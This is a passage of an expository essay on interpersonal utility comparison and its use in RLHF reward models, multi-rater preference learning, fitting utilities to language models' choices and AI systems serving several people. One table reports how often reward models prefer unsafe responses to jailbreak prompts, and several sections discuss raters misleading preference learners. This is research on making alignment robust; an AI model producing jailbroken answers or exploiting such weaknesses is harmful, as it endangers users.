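The same difficulty arises for one person, even without animals or moral theories. Tomasik quotes a 2013 example from AlexMennen in which someone prefers C to B and B to A. She thinks the step from A to C is equally likely to be 2 or 10 times as large as the step from A to B. She can choose either B for sure or a gamble with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A.

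| Her scale | B for sure | The gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 1 | 1 | 0.2 · (2 + 10)/2 = 1.2 | Gamble |
| A = 0, C = 1 | (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 | 0.2 · 1 = 0.2 | B |

Either scale would do if she knew her utility function. Because she doesn't, she also needs to know how the step from A to C under one candidate compares with the same step under the other. Let k be the size of that step under the 10-times function divided by its size under the 2-times function. The gamble is better when k is greater than 3. Setting B at 1 under both functions makes k equal to 5, which favors the gamble, while setting C at 1 makes k equal to 1, which doesn't.

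If she has a settled preference between B and the gamble, we can infer from it whether k is above or below 3, just as we can infer from the choices of Harsanyi's planner how the planner weighs one person against another. But if she hoped to work out that preference by averaging the two functions, she first has to decide how to compare them. If she is unsure because she doesn't yet know how much she will enjoy C, her memories of other pleasures may give her a common unit. If the two functions describe people with different values whom she might become, she has to compare their preferences as she would compare Ann's with Bob's.

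## Using the noise in choices as the unit, from psychophysics to reward models

Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may order either one on a given day, but hardly anybody hesitates between tea and seawater. If people choose more consistently and faster when they care more, the noise in their choices could give Ann and Bob a common unit for strength of preference, without anyone having to find an outcome or a good that matters equally to both. Psychologists have measured such noise since the nineteenth century, and AI developers now rely on it when they train chatbots on people's comparisons. Strength of preference here means how much is at stake for a person's welfare, except in the final part, which concerns language models' own choices.

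### The smallest difference someone can notice

A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person detects reliably, which psychologists usually define as detecting it in 75% of trials. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting every just noticeable increment of pleasure as equal, whoever feels it. He called this "a first principle incapable of proof".

In 1956, R. Duncan Luce used a utility function u and a threshold δ to describe people like the coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar. A person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) − u(y) > δ. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, point out that the threshold provides a unit. Multiplying u by 10 leaves a person's choices unchanged only if we multiply δ by 10 too, so we can divide both by δ and give everyone a threshold of 1. If Ann prefers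 x to y by two thresholds and Bob prefers y to x by one, Ann's preference is twice as strong in this unit. The count is accurate only to within one threshold, because choices don't reveal how u behaves between one threshold and the next.

This unit often agrees with common opinion. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres between the parking space and the door, while other drivers may not. Under Weber's law, from 1834, the smallest change people notice in a quantity such as weight is a constant fraction of what is already there. The thresholds are therefore equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, as Argenziano and Gilboa observe in another paper. If the law held for wealth, with a fraction of 1%, everyone in the playground dispute would give up one threshold, or 1% of their wealth, to get their way. The playground would then win by sixty to one, as it did with logarithmic utilities.

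Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz gave Edgeworth's idea an axiomatic form in 1952. Ng gives another in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Under his main axiom, from 1975, a change is an improvement if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody else notices a loss.

Take four people, and raise the utilities of the first two by exactly one threshold while lowering those of the other two by the same amount. If the gains were slightly larger, only the winners would notice, and the change would be an improvement. If the losses were slightly larger, only the losers would notice, and it would be a change for the worse. Assuming that social welfare varies continuously, it must stay the same at the threshold itself. Now make another change of this kind, in which the first and third people gain and the others lose:

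(0, 0, 0, 0) → (1, 1, −1, −1) → (2, 0, 0, −2).

Only the first and fourth people's levels have changed, and welfare is still the same. Taking two units from anyone and giving them to anyone else therefore makes no difference, and welfare depends only on the sum.

Argenziano and Gilboa assume instead that society has a threshold of its own. If only one person's goods change, society prefers the change exactly when she does. A change of one threshold for her must then be a change of one threshold for society, whoever she is. Society therefore adds up everyone's utilities, weighting each person's by 1/δ. The axiom deliberately leaves out changes that affect other people imperceptibly. Suppose everyone gives one cent to one recipient, and only the recipient notices. If society approved, it would have to approve again as each person took a turn as the recipient, and in the end everyone would have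 what they started with.

Neither set of axioms answers the main objection to the unit, which is that someone can tell two things apart without caring much about the difference. The agent who always takes green socks over red, but would give up nothing important for them, has a preference of at least one threshold. So does someone who can barely tell that her toothache has eased. If Ann trains as a taster and learns to distinguish ten steps between bad coffee and good, and Bob distinguishes only two, her preference for good coffee counts five times as much as his. The training may have made coffee matter more to her, or it may only have sharpened her palate. The unit can also undercount. If Weber's law holds for pain, a person in agony won't notice a small relief that would be obvious to someone with a mild headache, so there may be few steps between agony and comfort.

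### The Bradley–Terry model and its unit

A threshold of 75% is arbitrary, and we can avoid it by using the whole range of probabilities. Suppose that each time a person compares A and B, she adds a random error to each of her utilities, r(A) and r(B), and picks the option with the higher total. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the standard version, in which the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale τ. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution with the same scale, so

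P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))/τ)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a paper of 1952. Solving for the difference gives

(r(A) − r(B))/τ = ln(P / (1 − P)).

| How often she picks A | (r(A) − r(B))/τ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |

However many choices we observe, we can learn only the difference in utility divided by τ. Adding a constant to both utilities leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as does doubling both utilities and τ. Each person's scale therefore has an arbitrary zero, and its unit is that person's own noise. The just noticeable difference, defined as the utility gap at which a person chooses the higher-utility option 75% of the time, is always 1.10τ, so treating everyone's τ as equal means accepting Edgeworth's principle in another form.

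Suppose A and B differ by 2 on some common scale of welfare for both Ann and Bob. Ann's τ is 1 and Bob's is 4, because he answers while watching television. Ann picks her favourite 88% of the time and Bob picks his 62% of the time. Measured in units of noise (τ), the strength of her preference is 2 and his is 0.5, although they differ only in how carefully they answered.

Noise in comparisons has sources besides carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes answers that express a stable preference, answers that express a weak preference formed on the spot, and answers with no preference behind them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who must choose between options she finds incomparable. She may pick at random and later reverse herself, which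 makes her look nearly indifferent, though the person who couldn't choose between losing the pyramids and losing the panda cared about both losses.

One remedy in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is to estimate a separate noise parameter for each rater. This works if all the raters have the same utilities, since the rater whose choices depart from those utilities most often must be the noisiest. If their utilities differ in size, each rater's choices depend only on the ratio of utilities to noise, and no number of comparisons will separate the two.

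Researchers can also choose a unit that doesn't depend on noise. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask people to compare the overall results of policies for allocating donor hearts. They use about 40 questions to determine how much weight each participant gives to each goal, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list. Because doubling all the weights changes none of the answers, they scale each participant's weights so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1.

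These conventions are equivalent for a single participant but can give different results for a group. Suppose one participant cares only about the first of two goals and another cares about both equally. If each person's weights add up to 1, the first goal gets 75% of the combined weight. If the squares add up to 1, it gets about 71%. Under either convention, someone who cares passionately about transplants counts the same as someone who has never thought about them.

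### One reward model for many raters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses from a language model, and developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, while limiting how far it drifts from its earlier behaviour. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard reward model, a Bradley–Terry model that gives each response a single reward, whoever the rater was.

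Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer response A, 40% strongly prefer response B, and everyone always picks their favourite. A wins 60% of the comparisons. Write d for the fitted gap r(A) − r(B), with τ set to 1, and σ(d) for 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The developers choose the d that makes the data most probable, which means maximising

0.6 · ln σ(d) + 0.4 · ln(1 − σ(d)).

The maximum is at σ(d) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The table compares this value of d with the average difference in utility, assuming we can measure all the raters' preferences on one scale.

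| Strength for A (60% of raters) | Strength for B (40% of raters) | Average difference, A minus B | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 10 | −3.4 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.6 | 0.41 |

The fitted gap is the same in every row because raters who always make the same choice don't reveal how strongly they feel. The reward model treats disagreement between people the same as hesitation within one person, so a single person who wavered between A and B and picked A 60% of the time would also produce a gap of 0.41.

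Errors can help the fitted gap reflect preference strength. If every rater in the middle row chooses with τ = 1, the mild supporters of A pick it only 73% of the time, while the supporters of B almost always pick B. A then wins 44% of the comparisons and the fitted gap is −0.25, which correctly puts B ahead. But the gap is much too small, since the average difference is −3.4. And if all the preferences were ten times as strong, the mild supporters of A would also make almost no errors, and the gap would return to 0.41.

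### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general description of this problem. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly benefits the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

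Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of winning against the others. For example, if 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and 40% rank them B, C, A, then B's Borda count is 0.7 and A's is 0.6, so B gets a higher reward even though most raters prefer A.

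| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest reward, although A had a higher reward than B when there were only two responses. The minority puts A two places below B and the majority puts B one place below A, so the minority's preference counts for more. In effect, the Borda count measures the strength of a preference between two responses by how many of the other responses rank between them, a measure Hausman rejected as arbitrary. In RLHF, the number in between depends on which responses the developers happened to sample.

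Raters can exploit this. If the majority pretended to rank the responses A, C, B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Kleine Buening and colleagues have since proposed a learning method called the Median-of-MLEs that removes most of this incentive.

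The Borda count and the fitted rewards rank responses by average utility if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every response, and independently from one response to the next. The Pell Grant advice doesn't meet this condition, because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone when raters consistently pick the response they prefer.

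### How much welfare can comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss in average utility by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. In their model, every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user picks x over y with probability σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))), where β is the same for everyone and a higher β means more consistent choices.

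When each user makes only one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

If a user would pick her least favourite response over her favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34. So even with unlimited data, the average utility may be less than half of what was possible.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons are all ties. About 10.5% of users have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for every other. The remaining users have a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.05 for every other. When the special response is compared with another, the minority chooses it 99% of the time and the majority 44% of the time, so it is chosen 50% of the time overall. The special response has an average utility of about 0.105, compared with 0.045 for any other, but because every pair splits evenly,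 a method can only guess which response it is. With many responses, the guess will almost always be wrong. A preference of 1 is twenty times as strong as one of 0.05, but it moves the choice probability only about 8.6 times as far from 50%.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture. Standard RLHF has a higher distortion, at most the square of the bound (5.5 in the example) if the language model is free to move to any response.

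RLHF can do much worse when there is a limit on how far the language model may drift. Suppose 96% of users have utilities of 0.22 for response a, 0 for b and 1 for c, and the other 4% want only b. The language model hardly ever produces c, and the limit prevents it from learning to, but nearly all the comparisons involve c. Against c, b wins 4.9% of the time and a wins 4.6%, so b gets the higher reward and the language model learns to produce it. Yet a has five times the average utility of b, and about 70% of users would pick a over b in a direct comparison. Gölz and colleagues show that in such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and that it is unbounded if the pairs come from certain skewed distributions.

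These bounds assume answers to the questions that Robbins thought economists couldn't answer. Distortion is a ratio of averages, so it needs a meaningful zero. If we added 1 to all utilities in the example of the ties, the averages would be 1.105 and 1.045, and the ratio would fall from about 2.3 to 1.06. The shared β also makes noise the common unit. The model treats Bob, who answers while watching television, as having small utilities rather than a low β. A method with a distortion of 1 would therefore maximise average utility measured in units of noise, and whether that is average welfare depends on Edgeworth's principle.

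Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, keep these assumptions but allow a chatbot to give different answers to different users, based on information about them. If half the users want only one response and half want only another, any single mixture of the two gives users an average utility of 0.5, while a chatbot that gives each group the response it wants achieves 1. But a user may belong to several groups and can receive only one answer. Their algorithm learns a single policy that meets the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group simultaneously, and it approaches a distortion of 1 for groups whose members share a favourite. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

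### Ratings, response times and separate models

The coffee test used the ratings themselves as utilities, and we could ask raters how much better one response is than another. This rating margin is a direct judgement of difference, so it doesn't depend on errors. But *PEBS* (2026) notes that on a scale from 0 to 100, some raters stretch their scores, some compress them, and some start from a different baseline. It estimates a shift and a stretch for each rater, and pulls the estimates toward the average to make them more reliable.

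Such a correction improves predictions, but it can't separate differences in how people use the scale from differences in how much they care. If Ann rates three responses 40, 50 and 60 and Bob rates them 0, 50 and 100, removing the difference in stretch makes their preferences equally strong by convention, as variance normalisation does. This is right if Bob just uses more of the scale out of habit, but if he has five times as much at stake, the correction removes the difference we wanted to measure.

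Response times seem harder to misuse, since raters don't choose them deliberately. In a drift-diffusion model, which *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses to combine times with choices, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. Let the evidence drift toward her preferred option at a rate v, with a noise level of 1, and let the boundaries be at a distance a from the start. Then

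P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)) and average time T = (a/v) · tanh(av).

| v, with a = 1 | How often she picks her favourite | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 2.3 | 99% | 0.43 |
| 4.6 | 99.99% | 0.22 |

Doubling a strong preference from 2.3 to 4.6 barely changes a person's choices, but it halves their response time. This is why *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add the most information when preferences are strong.

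The unit still varies between people. Since 2P − 1 = tanh(av), dividing 2P − 1 by the average time gives v/a. If Bob has the same v as Ann but waits for twice as much evidence, his preference is half as strong as hers when measured by v/a, but twice as strong when measured by the log-odds of his choices, 2av. Multiplying the two measures gives 2v², which removes the effect of his caution. But v is the rate of drift relative to the noise in a person's evidence, and we set that noise to 1 for everybody. So the better method again assumes that Ann's noise and Bob's are equal. It also ignores the time they spend reading, which may be most of the total time for a long chatbot response.

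*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing one person's response times with another's. It sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then trains a reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. In tests on artificial data with simulated times, the method needed 61–83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to match its performance. For language models, it used agreement between raters instead of response times to indicate preference strength. This can go wrong in the same way as pooling, because 60 people who adore A and 40 who adore B agree no more than 100 people who hardly care but split the same way.

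Fitting a separate reward model to each group of raters at least stops opposing preferences from cancelling out, but it requires identifying the groups first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of rater takes rankings of three or more responses, because pairwise comparisons aren't enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy doesn't need groups, since it estimates a distribution of possible rewards for each response. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless.

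| Reward model | Prefers the unsafe response to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread of rewards, both, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spread of rewards, both, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. Estimating the spread of each response's rewards didn't help against jailbreaks until Siththaranjan and colleagues also judged responses by the low end of that spread. That rule favours responses nobody strongly objects to, which is sensible for safety. It could make matters worse in the Pell Grant example, because the information about the grant is what raters disagree about.

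If each group can have its own chatbot, its reward model doesn't need a unit in common with anyone else's. A common unit is needed when one response has to serve everybody. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* lists MaxMin-RLHF, which favours the group with the lowest reward, among the alternatives to pooling. Like any maximin rule, it requires reward levels that can be compared across groups. A Bradley–Terry model doesn't fix the zero of each group's rewards, so the developers have to decide what zero means for each group.

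### Exchange rates from a language model's choices

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to language models' choices between pairs of described outcomes. They used the fitted utilities to derive exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. Here, strength of preference means the trade-offs that a model's choices imply, without any assumption about welfare.

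An exchange rate of this kind compares outcomes for a single agent, so it needs no common unit. It also stays the same when the noise changes. When a model answers with a single word, developers can use a parameter called the sampling temperature to set how randomly it picks that word. Halving the temperature can turn a 76% preference into a 91% preference. All the fitted utility gaps then double, but outcomes that had equal utilities still do. Claims that one model cares more than another about something, however, depend on the temperature setting.

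A large exchange rate need not reflect a strong preference. Suppose the fitted utility of saving N people is 0.5 · ln N for one group and 0.5 · ln N + 1.15 for another. Given equal numbers, the model picks the favoured group 76% of the time. It is indifferent when the other group has e^(1.15/0.5) ≈ 10 times as many people, so the exchange rate is ten to one. If the coefficient on ln N were 1.15 for both groups, the rate would be only 2.7 to one, although the model would favour the same group just as often at equal numbers. The high rate comes largely from how little the model responds to numbers. With a coefficient of 0.5, it picks the larger of two groups of the same kind only 59% of the time when one is twice the size of the other. It is hard to read the rate as a judgement that one life is worth ten when the same model is nearly indifferent between saving one person and saving two.

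The fit may also treat answering habits as preferences. If we presented every pair in both orders, a model that always picks the first option would choose each outcome half the time, and we would conclude that it was indifferent between all the outcomes. A model that answers at random in 20% of cases can't pick its favourite more than 90% of the time, so no fitted gap can exceed 2.2.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate a model's preferences from the way it makes decisions. They cite several studies in which models' choices changed with the order of the options, the wording of the task or the method of asking. Their method estimates how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. At the same time, it estimates how often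 the model answers at random, repeats its last action or looks only one step ahead. They gave models 24 personas and compared the models' answers on 15 standard preference tests with their behaviour in three games about shared resources.

The preferences the tests revealed didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games. Preferences estimated from one game did help to predict choices in the others, so the models' behaviour wasn't merely noise. The evidence therefore supports treating some fitted utilities as real regularities in what a model does, but only in situations like those that produced them. An exchange rate between lives, for example, is estimated from short questions about hypothetical outcomes. We would have to observe the same model allocating medical aid to find out whether the rate predicts its choices there.

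## AI systems that act for several people

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo share a house and let an AI system run it. The system has learned each person's VNM utility function exactly, but the three functions have unrelated units, and the system can set the heating to only one temperature. Strength of preference here means the trade-offs each person accepts in gambles, except where we compare it with welfare.

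Abram Demski's essay *Comparing Utilities* (2020), written for AI alignment researchers, covers the decisions that the designer of an AI system acting for several people has to make. Some are moral, and others are technical once the moral ones are settled.

### From unanimity to weights

Demski starts with Pareto improvements, which are changes that benefit someone and harm nobody. If the system makes every such change and obeys the VNM axioms itself, then by a version of Harsanyi's theorem it acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the housemates' utilities. Although the proof is technical, requiring the system to follow unanimous preferences is a moral decision.

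AI training doesn't always meet even this requirement. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes earlier results on reward models that are linear in the features of a response. Such a model can give response b a higher reward than response a even though every rater chose a, and more training doesn't fix this.

The requirement also rules out very little when people disagree. If Cleo wants the exact opposite of whatever Bob wants, no change helps one without harming the other, so the system may choose anything. The choice then depends entirely on the weights, and setting them is a moral matter. For Demski, a utility monster is just someone with a very large influence under the designer's method of comparison. A designer who finds one should either change the method or defend the result.

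Even a common unit may not settle how to divide things fairly. Suppose Ann and Bob are splitting a dollar, and each person's utility rises by the same amount with every cent. All splits then have the same total utility, so a system that adds up utilities ranks giving Ann everything equal to giving her half. The Nash rule gives each of them 50 cents, but it needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if they fail to agree. If Bob could and would respond to a failure to agree by destroying $20 of Ann's money, without losing anything himself, the Nash rule gives him the whole dollar. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives him about 95 cents. Demski finds this disturbing because it rewards threats. A designer could instead set the disagreement point to what people would expect if the system served one of them chosen at random. Bob's threat then makes no difference, and each gets 50 cents.

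The designer must also decide whose preferences count. Demski asks whether a plant that reacts to its surroundings in fixed ways has preferences to some degree, and notes that bargaining rules would give animals little because they can't do us much harm. Designers can make a similar decision about people without noticing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled answers of unrepresentative contractors doesn't represent society's preferences.

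### Power over decisions and welfare

A system can act for a group by scaling each member's utilities and adding them up. Academian argues in *VNM expected utility theory* that dividing up normalised utility means sharing power over decisions, not welfare. If each member's stated utilities must have the same mean and variance over many decisions, nobody can dominate by always stating huge numbers.

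We can test this on a case with two decisions. Ann and Bob have the same illness, and the system must decide which of them gets the medicine, because there is only enough for one. It must also give the household's charity fund to either a forest or a library. Ann prefers the forest with strength 9 and getting the medicine herself with strength 1. Bob prefers getting the medicine himself with strength 9 and the library with strength 1. The illness is twice as painful for Ann, so treatment would add 20 to her welfare and 10 to Bob's. The choice of charity affects neither person's welfare.

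| Plan | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Total utility | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, Bob treated | 9 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Forest, Ann treated | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Library, Bob treated | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Library, Ann treated | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

Ann's and Bob's utilities have the same range and variance, so both normalisations select the first plan. Each person gets the outcome they prefer on the decision they care about more, which is a reasonable way to share power. But the person in more pain goes untreated, and the plan produces only half the achievable welfare. This example supports Academian's claim well. Whether the system should respect Ann's priorities or relieve her pain is a further moral question.

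Equal power doesn't guarantee equal success. If Cleo is a vegetarian who lives with two steak lovers, she can have as much say as each of them and still never get the dinner she wants.

Academian also discusses a case from Stuart Armstrong in which equal scaling over many decisions isn't enough. One project gives everyone on Earth 1 unit of utility. Another gives slightly over twelve billion units to a randomly chosen person and takes 1 unit from everyone else. With about six billion people, the totals are roughly equal. If the choice came up trillions of times, everyone would do about equally well either way. If it comes up only once, the second project makes one person enormously better off at everyone else's expense, which Academian calls an unfair distribution of power. Similarly, a household system can even things out over thousands of small decisions, but not over a single big one,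 such as whether to sell the house.

### Exaggerated preferences

If the system has to ask people for their utilities, they can lie. Suppose it chooses one of four films, a, b, c and d, for a large group, and Ann's true utilities are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Raising her score for a film makes a difference only if that film is nearly tied with another for first place. To find her expected gain, we multiply the chance of each near-tie by the difference in her utilities for the two films and add the results. Because the group is large, this sum hardly depends on the score she gives. If it is positive, she should give the film the highest score allowed, and if it is negative, the lowest.

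Under the zero-one rule, Ann should therefore report only 0s and 1s. If all near-ties are equally likely, she gives a 1 to the films she likes more than average and a 0 to the others. When everyone does this, the rule becomes approval voting, where people approve or reject each option and the option with the most approvals wins. The reports then don't show how strongly anyone prefers one approved film to another.

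Variance normalisation penalises this kind of exaggeration. When Ann raises b's score to match a's and lowers c's to match d's, she increases the variance of her report, so the system shrinks all her scores. The table gives her expected gain when all near-ties are equally likely. We can compare gains only under the same rule.

| Rule | Report | Scores for a, b, c, d | Ann's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
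| Zero-one | Honest | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.83 |
| Zero-one | Exaggerated | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Variance | Honest | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 2.24 |
| Variance | Exaggerated | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2.00 |

Under variance normalisation, Ann cannot raise her expected gain by misreporting her utilities. That gain is proportional to the covariance between her scores and her true utilities. When the variance of the scores is fixed, the covariance is greatest if the scores are proportional to the utilities.

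Demski notes that this result requires everyone to share the same beliefs about which outcomes are likely. Suppose Ann believes that only b and c can win. An honest report puts b ahead of c by 0.89. She could instead report 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, which has the same variance and puts b ahead by 2.83. But if she is wrong and a can win, she has helped to defeat her favourite film. Under the zero-one rule, she could put b as far ahead of c as possible by reporting 1, 1, 0 and 0, without ranking b above a.

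This may partly explain a warning that Demski reports from Jameson Quinn, a voting theorist on LessWrong. Quinn thinks shared beliefs are far from realistic, and that variance normalisation encourages particularly bad strategic voting. He also objects that we should judge a voting method by its results, not by whether it makes people honest. Demski didn't fully understand Quinn's reasons, but concluded that range normalisation was probably better in practice because approval voting works fairly well. Quinn recommended 3-2-1 voting, in which people rate each option good, OK or bad. Demski notes that this doesn't provide a theory of how to combine utilities.

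Some rules limit what people can gain by lying. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) proves that when a group divides a budget by the Nash rule, nobody can more than double their utility by misreporting it. The proof covers all concave utility functions with no negative values. The designer must first fix the zero point of each person's utility, because the ratio between two utilities depends on where zero is set.

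If the system could read preferences directly, people couldn't lie about them, but they could still gain by changing what they want. Under the zero-one rule, Ann would do better by her present preferences if she came to dislike b as much as d whenever a and b were the leading films. Demski suggests that political outrage and black-and-white thinking may be real examples of this. A faction leader could exploit the same incentive by persuading followers that a compromise they would have accepted is intolerable.

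### People who care about each other

Another difficulty arises when people's utilities include each other's. Suppose Sandy's utility S is her personal gain s plus half of Alice's utility, and Alice's utility A is her personal gain a plus a fifth of Sandy's:

S = s + 0.5A and A = a + 0.2S.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives S = s + 0.5a + 0.1S, so

S = (s + 0.5a)/0.9 and A = (a + 0.2s)/0.9.

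With positive weights, the equations have a sensible solution only if the product of the two weights is less than 1. Demski gives the example of two lovers, Avery and Briar, who care only about each other's utility. Their equations require only that the two utilities be equal, so any shared value is a solution.

If the system adds up Sandy's and Alice's utilities, the total is

S + A = (1.2s + 1.5a)/0.9.

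Alice's personal gains count 1.25 times as much as Sandy's because Sandy is more generous. To give their personal gains equal weight, the system would have to multiply S by 1.6 before adding.

These weights depend on the unit. If we double Alice's scale, so that A′ = 2A, Sandy's weight on Alice's utility falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and Alice's weight on Sandy's rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Neither person has changed, and the product of the weights is still 0.1. But the total is now

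S + A′ = (1.4s + 2.5a)/0.9,

where *a* is still on the original scale, so Alice's personal gains count about 1.79 times as much as Sandy's. It therefore means nothing to say that Sandy gives Alice's utility half the weight of her own personal gains until we have fixed the units. Sandy's choices don't reveal where her personal gains end and her concern for Alice begins, either. The system could know S and A exactly and still have to guess s and a.

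Demski worries that adding up such utilities punishes altruists. Suppose four of five siblings give each of the others' utilities a weight of 0.1, while the fifth, Primus, gives them 0.2. Solving the five equations shows that each of the four gives a weight of about 0.161 to Primus's personal gains and about 0.176 to those of each of the other three. Demski suggests that the siblings should count only each other's personal gains, so that the four give Primus's gains the same weight as each other's, 0.1. But a system that adds up all five utilities still gives Primus's personal gains a weight of 1.4 and everyone else's 1.5.

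One reply is that Primus should get less weight because he already benefits when the system helps his siblings. Demski worries about the incentive this creates. If utilitarianism is like a coalition people choose to join, it shouldn't favour members who care only about themselves.

### Learning several people's goals while serving them

In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person whose payoffs it doesn't know, and learns about them from what she does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. In the paper's main model, each person's payoffs over the available actions add up to 1. If we also set each person's lowest payoff to 0, this is the mean-min rule, which favours people who like only a few of the actions.

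A robot acting for one person can copy her choices, but a robot acting for several people may never see any of them choose the action with the highest total payoff, however long it watches. Suppose two people's payoffs for three actions are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The second action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person ever chooses it because each gets 0.6 from another action.

People may also mislead the robot. Suppose it sets the heating to the average of the temperatures that Ann and Bob choose while it is learning. Ann wants 24 °C and Bob chooses 18 °C. If Ann chooses 2 · 24 − 18 = 30 °C, the average is 24 °C. A theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that someone can almost always gain by misleading the robot when the choices people make during training have little effect on their own lives. The only deterministic methods that prevent this let one person decide or allow only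 two possible results. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a person can quickly calculate the best way to mislead a robot that uses any of a common family of learning methods.

Their solution is to make people live with what they demonstrate. If Ann has to spend enough time at 30 °C while the robot learns, lying isn't worth it. Let payoffs run from 0 to M, let γ be the smallest gap between anyone's best payoff and a lower one, and let β be how much people care about the training period compared with the robot's later behaviour. By choosing anything but her favourite, Ann loses at least βγ during training and gains at most M afterwards, so honesty is always best if

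β > M/γ.

This condition is demanding, but smaller values of β also help. Fickinger and colleagues consider a plurality vote with three voters and three options. When voting has no direct consequences, a third of all possible utility functions give a voter reason to adapt to how others vote. When the consequences matter as much as the result (β = 1), only a ninth do. They illustrate the danger with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist comments within a day in 2016. Tay learned from people who risked nothing by tweeting, and Fickinger and colleagues suggest that it wouldn't have learned to make such comments from people's work accounts.

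Multiplying one person's payoffs by 10 doesn't change that person's M/γ, so the protection against lying works without a common unit. The robot still needs a common unit to maximise the sum of people's payoffs.

### Where recent proposals get their unit

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) aims for a reward model that represents the unweighted sum of users' utilities. It justifies this with Harsanyi's theorem and the condition that society treats users symmetrically. But the symmetry condition, like the anonymity condition of Blackorby and colleagues, assumes that the users' utilities already share a unit.

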